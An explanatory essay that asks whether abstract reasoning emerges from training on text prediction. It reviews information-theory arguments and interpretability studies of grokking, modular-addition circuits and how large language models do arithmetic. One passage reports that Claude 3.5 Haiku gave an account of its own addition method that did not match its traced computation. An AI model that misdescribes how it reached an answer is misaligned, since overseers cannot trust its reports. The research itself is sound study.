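# Does abstract reasoning emerge as a convergent side effect of training on hard prediction tasks?

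## Why predicting well might require reasoning

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. The best-known examples, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are neural networks. They compute their output by doing simple arithmetic on the input and on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights mainly by training the network to predict text, much of it from the internet. During this training, nobody writes rules of arithmetic or logic into the network, and the training procedure measures only how well it predicts. Yet many of the resulting models can add numbers, infer a rule from a few examples and solve problems unlike those in their training text.

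Good prediction may require reasoning. Some texts are hard to continue without working out what is happening in them, so a network that keeps getting better at continuing them would have to learn to reason. If this is right, different networks should repeatedly develop reasoning, which would suggest that general reasoning is fairly easy to find. Alternatively, networks may predict well mostly by using stored facts and superficial regularities, which can pass for reasoning until the material becomes unfamiliar.

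### Next-token prediction

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each position in a text the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits, 1/1,024 costs 10 bits, and certainty about the right token costs nothing. The average over a text of n tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

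L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. So a network with the lowest possible loss would assign the right probabilities to sentences, arguments and entire books, even though it predicts only one token at a time.

Gradient descent lowers the loss through a very large number of small steps. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It does not compare different methods of prediction. A complicated computation forms inside the network only if small steps lead to it, which mostly means that partial versions of it must already have improved prediction a little.

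In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an experiment in which a volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the correct letter after each miss. The volunteer got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%. The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible. Shannon observed that the whole passage could be recovered from a record of the misses alone, because an exact twin of the volunteer would make the same guesses and need correcting only in the same places. A better guesser leaves a shorter record, so in this sense predicting a text and compressing it are the same task.

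Shannon's figures also show how much different kinds of knowledge improve prediction. For a guesser who knows nothing about English, each character, drawn from 26 letters and the space, has an uncertainty of log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits. Knowing letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03, letter-pair frequencies to 3.32, and word frequencies to about 2.14. For a person who could see the preceding 100 letters, it was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Word frequencies alone therefore account for 2.6 of the 3.5 to 4.2 bits by which a person's knowledge reduces the uncertainty. The remainder has to cover grammar, idiom and knowledge of the subject as well as any reasoning. Shannon credited his volunteers with familiarity with the language and made no claim about reasoning.

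Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, estimated the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less and argued that predicting text as well as a person is equivalent to solving artificial intelligence. GPT-2's results make that equivalence hard to believe, at least if prediction is measured by average loss. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 reached 0.98 bits per character on text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, which is within the range Shannon estimated for people. Yet it predicted the right word only 52.66% of the time on LAMBADA, a test made of passages whose last word people can guess once they have read enough of the context. The comparison with Shannon is loose, because the texts differ and GPT-2 could use much more context than the 100 letters in Shannon's experiment. Still, a network can evidently match people's average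 by doing better on the easy characters and worse on the ones that depend on following the story.

### Reasoning, memorising and shortcuts

Abstract reasoning means applying a rule to the relations between items, so that the rule still works when the items change. Suppose a network has to predict the next word of "Anna is older than Ben. Ben is older than Carla. The oldest is". It could have memorised the passage. It could also have learned to repeat the first name, which works whenever writers list people from oldest to youngest. Or it could work out the order from the stated relations, which would also work with unfamiliar names, longer chains and sentences in any order.

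Repeating the first name is a shortcut, meaning a computation that predicts well on the training data by using a regularity that fails elsewhere. It gives "Ben" if the two sentences about age are swapped. Working out the order is a general procedure, which gives the right answer on every case of this kind, including cases unlike those in training. All of these methods produce "Anna" on the original passage, so we cannot distinguish them by the loss on such passages. A network may also combine them, using memorised answers for famous cases and a shortcut or general procedure for the rest.

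Reasoning would be a side effect of prediction in the sense that the training loss contains no term for it, so if reasoning appears, it appears because it lowered the loss. This leaves open how the network works inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a human being is a predictor of the next sensation, and neither description explains how the thinking works. The term "side effect" could still mislead, because web text includes textbooks and worked solutions, so the data may demonstrate reasoning at length even though the objective doesn't specify it.

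"Convergent" has two senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Reasoning is convergent across runs if different training runs and network designs arrive at the same kind of reasoning when they learn from similar data. It is convergent across tasks if networks also arrive there when trained to predict different things, such as English, computer code and perhaps something that is not language at all. Networks trained on web text might all pick up the same methods because web text is full of them, in which case reasoning would be convergent only across runs. Claims about how easy general reasoning is to find depend mostly on convergence across tasks.

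### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for reasoning as a convergent side effect of prediction rests on four premises.

1. The data premise: some data can be predicted better only by computing what produced them, or something that amounts to it.
2. The capacity premise: a network of feasible size can represent that computation.
3. The search premise: gradient descent finds it, rather than a shortcut that predicts almost as well.
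4. The transfer premise: what gradient descent finds also works on other tasks.

Researchers can examine the data premise without training a network, because it concerns only the data. They can sometimes prove that no fast method can predict a sequence. More often, they compare the best score achievable from surface statistics with the score of a predictor that knows the process that generated the data. The difference, in bits, is how much a predictor could gain by working out that process. Related research tries to measure how much structure a computer with limited time could learn from a data set.

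The natural evidence for the capacity premise is a set of weights that demonstrably performs the task, and the natural counter-evidence is a proof that no network with a given number of layers can perform it. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever (2023)*, a transcript of a public conversation, the OpenAI co-founder recalled relying on this premise around 2010. He explained that a large and deep network can be configured to solve a hard task, while the methods popular at the time could not represent a good solution under any configuration. He added that the bottleneck then was being able to train such networks at all.

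Only experiments on trained networks can test the search premise, because it concerns what a particular procedure does in practice. These experiments have to establish which computation the network uses, and a good score is not enough to show that. To test for transfer, the experimenter also gives the trained network a task it did not train on and checks whether it performs better, or learns faster, than a network that starts from random weights.

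### An ideal predictor and a real one

The search premise holds by design in the theory Solomonoff (1964) presented in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. He treated nearly every problem of induction as continuing a long sequence of symbols. In one of his models, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the programs that make a universal computer print it. The modern version gives each program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far. The probability of each possible next symbol is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print it next.

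The digits of π show how this method favours computing over storing. A program that stores the first million digits needs more than three million bits and can't predict the next digit. A program that calculates π might need only a few thousand. Since each extra bit halves a program's weight, nearly all the weight goes to programs that calculate. Shortcuts do little better than storage in the long run, because the method discards a program at its first mistake. If a program generated the data, the predictor's total error is finite, and the shorter that program is, the tighter the bound on the error.

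Solomonoff acknowledged in 2009, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the method is incomputable, meaning no computer can carry it out, but maintained that this does not inhibit its use for practical prediction. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly invoke Solomonoff induction when they try to understand modern deep learning. The comparison supports the argument only if gradient descent has a similar inductive bias, or tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It might, but gradient descent starts from a single random network and adjusts it step by step, whereas Solomonoff's predictor weighs all programs at once. His weighting also ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it runs for centuries, while a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token.

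In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues applied the idea to real networks. They observed that a translation exercise can be written as a sequence of an instruction, an English text and a French text. Supervised training, in which people mark the part that counts as the answer, scores the network only on the French. Language modelling scores it on the whole sequence, including the French, so the best possible solution to language modelling is also a best solution to the supervised task. On this basis, Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks found in ordinary text "in order to better predict them".

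"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" argues that predicting text and performing language tasks share a best solution, but acknowledges that training may not get near it. In the paper's preliminary experiments, learning was much slower than with explicit supervision. The full-scale model, GPT-2, was trained on about eight million web pages. Without any training on the CoQA reading test, it scored 55 out of 100 on the F1 scale, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. Performance also rose steadily with model size across tasks. These results support the premise that training on prediction transfers to other language tasks. They don't show how the network found its answers, and a reading test can be partly solved by picking a plausible phrase from the passage.

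### The detective novel

Sutskever gave the best-known illustration of this idea in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. He described a detective novel with an intricate plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the culprit, and the text stops just before the name. Predicting the next word well requires solving the case. Sutskever said that better prediction of such words goes with better understanding of the text, because text is a "projection of the world" and a network that compresses it well must represent the process that produced it.

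The step from understanding to reasoning came largely from Huang. In another transcript of the same conversation, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO) (2023)*, the remark that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning appears to be Huang's. Sutskever replied more cautiously that reasoning is not a very well-defined concept and that the networks' reasoning was not yet at the level of some of their other abilities, though he said that asking them to think out loud had proved very effective.

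The example supports the data premise well, but putting numbers to it shows why the search premise is a separate matter. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a reader who gives each a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits when the name appears, and solving the case beforehand reduces that loss to almost zero. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 bits per token, the total loss is 200,000 bits, so solving the mystery saves only 0.0015% of it. If predicting punctuation slightly better saved a tenth of a bit on each of 5,000 commas, it would save 500 bits, over 160 times as much.

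A network can also save some or all of the same 3 bits without reasoning. If reviews in the training data give away the ending, it can memorise the answer. If authors in this genre nearly always choose the culprit from the same three types of character, a network that has learned this pattern can cut its loss to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. That is almost half the possible reduction, achieved without using any clues. Poor reasoning can even be worse than none. A predictor that puts 90% on one suspect and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 0.15 bits when it is right and 6.1 when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, its average loss is 3.1 bits, slightly more than it would get by guessing evenly among all the suspects. A half-formed ability to solve mysteries may therefore not reduce the loss until the network also learns how confident to be in its answers.

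So prediction rewards reasoning, but weakly, and cheaper gains tend to come first, because common patterns affect the loss in every batch of text.

The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of reasoning, though. A reader who suspects the right person by chapter three will also be better at predicting the evasions and false alibis that follow. The same skill at inference may also help predict legal judgments, proofs and computer programs. Suppose that a training set of ten trillion tokens contained one such 3-bit puzzle in every 100,000 tokens. That makes 100 million puzzles and 300 million bits. Storing the answers would take about as many bits as it saved, whereas a general procedure that took 10 million bits to specify would save thirty times that many. Solomonoff's predictor would therefore give the procedure far more weight than the stored answers. For gradient descent, the puzzles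 are still only 0.0015% of the loss, and whether so small a signal is enough depends on how easily small steps can assemble the procedure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took the data premise further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can be far harder than producing it. He was responding to the common assumption that a network trained on human text can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, while a predictor has to anticipate them. Sutskever also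 challenged the claim that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance when Dwarkesh Patel put it to him.

This seems correct as an argument about the reward, since better inference keeps lowering the loss well beyond human ability. But Yudkowsky conceded that GPT will obviously not factor products of large primes, so in his own first example the data premise holds and the network still does not learn the computation. He also pointed out that a network has only a couple of hundred serial steps, one per layer, to predict text that people spent hours on. (Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, loosens that limit.) Commenters on the essay objected that its argument does not fully support its title. A prediction task does not determine what kind of thing the network becomes, and the lowest theoretically possible loss is a poor guide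 to the loss a given network will reach. Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do. Networks could converge with one another on methods that no person uses.

### Three ways of looking for reasoning

The reward alone does not determine what a network learns, so researchers have to examine trained networks. They mainly use out-of-distribution tests, probes and causal interventions.

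An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data. For the detective novel, it might be a newly written mystery in which the clues point strongly to the sort of character that the genre never makes guilty. A general procedure would still work there, but a shortcut built on genre habits would fail. It is hard to be sure that the cases really are different. Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training text because so many test sets draw on Wikipedia, but they found that the text still contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in a reading test they were using. Today's training sets are far larger, which makes such overlap harder to rule out. A network may also pass by using a broader shortcut that the experimenter did not think to rule out. Failure is ambiguous too, because a network with a sound procedure can fail on an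 unfamiliar format or an input longer than any in its training data.

A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some quantity off a network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as they process a text. If a probe could identify the culprit from the activations a chapter before the end, the network would have represented the solution before it had to output it. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recounts an early finding of this general kind from OpenAI. A small network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews contained a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The network may represent the culprit's identity as a by-product and base its prediction on something else. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from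 the raw clues, which is why researchers keep probes simple and often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

A causal intervention checks whether the network uses what the probe found. The researcher changes the activations that seem to encode "the gardener did it" so that they encode "the cook did it", lets the network continue, and sees whether the predicted name changes to the cook. This gives stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe does, but it is not conclusive. The edit may put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. If the prediction doesn't change, the network may have a second route to the same answer. A successful edit establishes the mechanism only for the inputs the researcher tried, so the network may still use a shortcut on others.

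## Addition in small networks and in language models

Researchers have studied addition both in small networks trained only to add and in language models, which learn it from ordinary text that includes sums in invoices, tables and homework. They have worked out in great detail how the small networks compute their answers. Comparing the two settings shows what gradient descent produces when addition is the entire task and when it is a tiny part of the loss.

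### A network that only adds

The small networks perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and the experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the others. Each number is a single token, and nothing about the token for 57 indicates that it follows 56 or ends in a 7, so the network can learn how the numbers are related only from the sums.

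In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights, on tables like this one for addition, division and other operations. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between token positions, with feed-forward layers, which compute on the information at each position. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, a network got almost every training problem right within 1,000 steps. It was still guessing on the remaining problems, so it had only memorised the training answers. Its accuracy on the unseen problems improved very little in the first 100,000 steps, but by about a million steps it was getting nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking".

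The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. One of their tables listed the results of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. When the networks trained on 25–30% of that table, removing another 1% of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% of the table would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data the delay mostly disappears, and accuracy on new problems rises nearly in step with accuracy on the training problems. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training problems but failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the table.

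In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network to find out what it learns. It was a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

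The network had learned to add by rotating. On a clock face, neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The wrap-around needs no separate rule because a full turn returns the hand to where it started.

In the network, each number is represented by the cosine and sine of its angle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

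cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. These scores are logits, which the network converts into probabilities.

A single clock with 113 hours would work poorly, because an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. The network instead uses several clocks that turn at different speeds, so a wrong answer that scores well on one will score badly on the others. Nanda and colleagues' main example has five clocks, which move by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn from one number to the next. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

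Periodic patterns in the weights would only suggest this algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues tested it with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to measure the effect. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the network's other computations were slightly hurting its performance. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

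Knowing the algorithm also allowed them to look for it during training, before it affected the test results. They measured how well the network did using only the key frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. In the first phase, which lasted 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the second, up to epoch 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually formed and the network relied on it increasingly for the training pairs, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only in the third phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, as the network lost the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still describes grokking in this way. A sudden jump in ability therefore need not mean that gradient descent found the solution suddenly.

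### Why the general solution can replace memorised answers

By epoch 1,400 the network was already predicting its training pairs almost perfectly, so it is puzzling that it went on to build a second method over the next 8,000 epochs. Better prediction had little left to offer. But the training loss contained another term, called weight decay, which penalises large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

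The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that this penalty causes training to favour the general method. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that computes an answer, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

Efficiency matters because prediction loss keeps falling after the network gets every answer right, as long as it becomes more confident. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 points higher than that of each of the 112 wrong answers. The loss is then about 0.005 nats. With a lead of 20 points, it is about 0.0000002. Larger weights can increase the lead, but weight decay penalizes them. If two circuits both get the training pairs right, gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the one that produces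 more confidence for the same size of weights and shrinking the other.

A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional pair it stores. The rotation algorithm handles new pairs without change, so the weight it needs doesn't depend on the size of the training set. There should then be a critical amount of data above which the rotation algorithm needs less weight than memorising. Grokking happens above that threshold if the network also learns the rotation algorithm more slowly than it memorises.

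Varma and colleagues tested the premise by measuring separately how large the weights had to be for each method. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm did not. More surprisingly, the theory predicted that a network could lose the general method after learning it. To test this, they trained networks on the whole table until the networks added perfectly, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to nearly zero. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, and the collapse also occurred on other tasks. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 training runs ended up with a mixture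 of the two methods, including one that got 83% of the test sums right.

So gradient descent doesn't favour general procedures as such. It replaces even a working one with memorisation if memorising becomes more efficient, as it does when there is too little data. If the set of possible inputs is small, memorising may be more efficient even when the training data includes all of them. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, a general circuit that was less efficient than memorising never developed.

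Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because Power and colleagues' best-known run, the division example with the million-step delay, used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (measures that discourage a network from overfitting). Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a weaker built-in tendency in the same direction as weight decay, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay is reduced. That seems plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

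A network can learn a rule without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. As Varma and colleagues point out, the sharp transition depends on circuits falling into two clusters, those that memorise and those that are slower to learn but work on every input, with nothing in between. They expect a language model to have many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. A partly general rule, such as one that works for all even numbers, could then appear early and remain useful.

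### Do different runs find the same algorithm?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change in a network's design can lead to a different algorithm. They named Nanda and colleagues' rotation method the Clock. The Clock has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which an attention layer can do because the amount of information it moves depends on the inputs. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention to treat every position alike. Those networks also learned to add, but by a method the researchers called the Pizza.

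The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle and takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint lies at 30°, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, 2 and 8, or 3 and 9, because their midpoints are all at the centre although their sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles. An example network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

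The outputs of the two algorithms also differ. With the Pizza, the network's confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, because the midpoint of distant numbers is close to the centre. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, the learned method switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza. Some networks contained several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used methods without any circle.

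Researchers had a similar dispute about permutations, or rearrangements of a list. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that researchers first proposed a generalised Clock for both addition and permutations, in which the network represents each rearrangement as an operation on a space, much as it represents a number as a rotation. Another group then examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found that they used cosets instead. A coset is a block of related elements, such as the numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, or the rearrangements that put the same item first. Power and colleagues had already noticed that the output weights of a network trained on permutations of five objects formed clusters corresponding to cosets. That fits the second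 account, although clusters in the weights don't establish how the network computes.

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem identifies a number from its remainders, each of which rules out most of the candidates. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to provide exact remainders, so the networks use approximate ones. A neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on one of the rotating clocks. Each clock leaves a different set of likely answers, and only the correct sum is likely on all of them.

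This theory predicts that the number of clocks required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, its formula implies that with four clocks at random speeds, the correct answer has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight clocks would be enough. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with attention set up to produce Clocks or Pizzas, as well as simpler networks without attention, and varied the depth and the modulus. The number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in the simplest kind of network, which has a single hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs. That kind uses every available frequency, and the number available is about half the modulus.

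Networks from different training runs therefore share a general method. They represent numbers as waves, use several frequencies to gather overlapping evidence, and output the answer that fits best. They differ in which frequencies they use, how many, and how they combine the two inputs. Saying that they learn "the same algorithm" at this level is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a loose enough description would fit almost any working solution. This description has some content because it makes the logarithmic prediction, which a network could have violated.

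Both the Clock and the Pizza work on sums that were not in the training data, which matters more to the argument that reasoning is convergent than the plan they share. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one kind of table, so the convergence is mostly across runs. The networks also generalize only narrowly. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 has no token for 114, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could add modulo 97 without further training.

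### Addition learned from text

Language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. Only a small proportion of tokens depend on a sum, and a model can often guess these reasonably well from the size of the numbers or from having seen the same sum before.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic without special training. These language models have 8, 70, 6.9 and 6 billion weights, respectively. The researchers gave them short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", for the four basic operations. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it receives each of these numbers as a whole symbol, as the small networks do.

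They first found which parts of the model affect its answers by copying activations from one arithmetic problem into another and checking whether the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) carry the numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, the feed-forward layers build up the answer at that position. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, are enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

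Each of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to categories like these. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raised the probability of 158 a little, and together they made it the most likely answer. The researchers called this "a bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a simple rule that narrows down the answer without determining it.

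Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which their rule applied, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

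Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found no sign of a late switch in mechanism like the one in grokking. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at step 23,000, the earliest stage they examined at which it was good at arithmetic, and they accumulated gradually until training ended at step 143,000. The researchers concluded that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. In the terms of Varma and colleagues' theory, training on text seems to have produced partly general rules that fall between the two clusters of circuits.

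In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line gives the number's approximate size, the circle of period 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and the circle of period 10 corresponds to its last digit.

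To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it one sum, such as a′ + b, and replaced its representation of a′ with one calculated from the helix formula for a different number, a. If the model uses the helix, this should make a + b more likely as the answer. Inserting the model's own activations for a raised the logit of a + b by 8.34. The nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

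Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They identify this process as the Clock algorithm and take it as evidence that models trained on general text naturally learn complex mathematical algorithms.

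Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the helix is better than their evidence for the Clock. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Both algorithms begin with numbers on circles and end with a rotated answer, so finding those two stages in a model doesn't show which algorithm it uses. The helix for the sum also had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at adding. They suspect that a difference in its feed-forward layers explains this. They allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

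*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes 36 + 59. It describes two paths working in parallel. One adds approximate values of the inputs and gets something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate therefore only has to be within 5 of the true answer for the last digit to determine the exact sum.

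When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation matched what people write about addition but not the traced computation. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

The three accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation in different terms. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a last-digit rule. A neuron that follows a slower wave is active over a range of neighbouring sums, so it would look like a range rule. Haiku's two paths also correspond to parts of the helix. The line and the circle of period 100 give the approximate size, and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept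 that such waves contribute, but think they describe only part of a more varied mechanism.

The main disagreement is over whether these pieces amount to an algorithm. The evidence so far suggests that the wave-like representation is real and the models rely on it, but that the pieces together fall short of a general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for individual neurons recover about 75% of the performance that the real neurons give, so other mechanisms could still contribute a good deal. GPT-J and Pythia got about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, though such sums must be common in web text, and all three models did worse with larger numbers. The helix also explained other tasks less well, including integer division and solving x − a = 0 for x. A clean Clock algorithm for addition would explain both the errors and their pattern.

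Still, the two kinds of model add in somewhat similar ways. Both combine overlapping clues about the answer, none sufficient alone, and output the number that fits best. The language models' circles have periods that suit decimal notation, while the small networks use whatever frequencies developed from their random starting weights.

### Numbers too long to have seen

None of these studies tests the models out of distribution, because all their sums involve small numbers. Long numbers provide such a test, because almost no sum of two 20-digit numbers will have appeared in the training text. A model also has to handle carries across many tokens to add them, but the school method works for numbers of any length.

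*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that every leading model in its tests got worse at addition as the numbers grew longer. Most errors were of two types. In one, the model lined the numbers up incorrectly, as if it had shifted one of them by a place. In the other, it carried when two digits added up to 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

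The model made carrying errors largely as if it had a fixed probability p of failing at each close call, independently of the others. The probability of handling n close calls correctly is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, the model would correctly answer a sum with ten close calls 60% of the time, and one with thirty only 21% of the time. Someone who knows the rule for carrying can also make mistakes, but they would not need to cluster around 9 and 10, because for an exact rule a total of 10 is no harder than a total of 15.

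In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why they cluster there. They had a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solve 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers, and examined its activations as it wrote each digit. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into a column before it has written any of the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues found that its activations varied smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. This is the total of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. Its whole-number part is the true carry.

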